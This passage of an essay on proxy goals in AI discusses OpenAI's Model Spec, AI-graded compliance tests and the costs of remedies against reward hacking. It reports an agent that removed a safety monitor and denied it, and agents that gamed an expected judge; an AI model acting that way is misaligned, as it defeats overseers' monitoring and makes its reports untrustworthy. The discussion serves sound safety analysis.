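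The new text of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses proxies quite directly. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against models that follow instructions only literally, aim at immediate approval, or privately decide what someone "really" wants. It says a model should raise consequences that people may have overlooked and then let them decide. Under these rules, robots told to lower the crime rate would tell the city how a curfew would restrict residents' liberty. They would not impose one on the theory that residents secretly want it, and they would not suppress complaints.

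Mowshowitz welcomes the new section on supporting oversight and correction, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. OpenAI also now lets users override its guidance on side effects. This may change little in practice, but side effects are the kind of damage that proxies usually miss. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI is exploring new training methods to teach the values and will share results later. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the document. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

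Checking whether a model follows the Model Spec requires judging its behaviour, and that judgement is another proxy. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of compliance with an earlier version of the Spec, which uses 596 short conversations, each with a note on what compliance would mean. GPT-5 Thinking grades every answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer complies if its median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

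The model that did the grading also got the best score. A misunderstanding shared by the grader and the model it grades would not show up in the score, though the result doesn't prove favouritism. Guo and Wolfe compared the grader's verdicts with human labels on invented answers, which should catch some of these errors. They also warn against taking the overall scores too seriously, since the test treats trivial and serious failures alike. The test covers simple everyday conversations, not the long tasks in which agents have cheated most dramatically, so an agent that removed its monitor would lose no points for it. *SpecEval* (2025) also used AI judges to check 16 models from six developers against the developers' own guidelines, and found gaps of up to 20%.

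A compliance grade is still a better proxy than a crime count, because the grader compares the whole answer with a description of what people want, and outsiders can read the same description and dispute the verdict. But if developers train a model to raise the grade, it may learn to satisfy the grader instead of the people who wrote the rules, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do in July 2026 with the judge they expected. So even with a written statement of intent, developers still need a test they don't train on and a judge who is hard to fool.

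### Who pays for caution?

Some remedies need far more resources or sacrifice far more performance than others. Inoculation prompting needs only a few extra words, and Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they used it on data without cheating. This probably helps explain why Anthropic already uses it in training. Debate needs several models and a judge's time. In the examples above, holding back a second score as an audit reduced the winning plan's benefit from 2.65 to 2.29, and the quantilizer achieved an average of 84 when the best honest plan was worth 100. Early stopping gave up a sizeable share of the reward even in small artificial worlds. MONA lowers the measured reward almost by definition, and nobody knows how much it would limit a very capable system.

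The developer bears these costs, while much of the benefit goes to people who never chose the product. Competition makes this worse when buyers see only the proxy. Suppose one company's robots prevent some crime, while a rival's robots reduce recorded crime much more by discouraging victims from reporting it. A city that looks only at the police figures will buy from the rival, and the careful company may go out of business.

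Customers who can measure the true goal will sometimes reward caution. The model trained with MONA wrote better programs, so customers who ran their own tests would have preferred it. Likewise, a city with a good survey of victims would choose the careful company's robots. When the harm is rare, delayed or falls on someone else, customers have little reason to pay for protection against it. A law that required every company to take the same precautions would stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones, but only in countries that enforced it.
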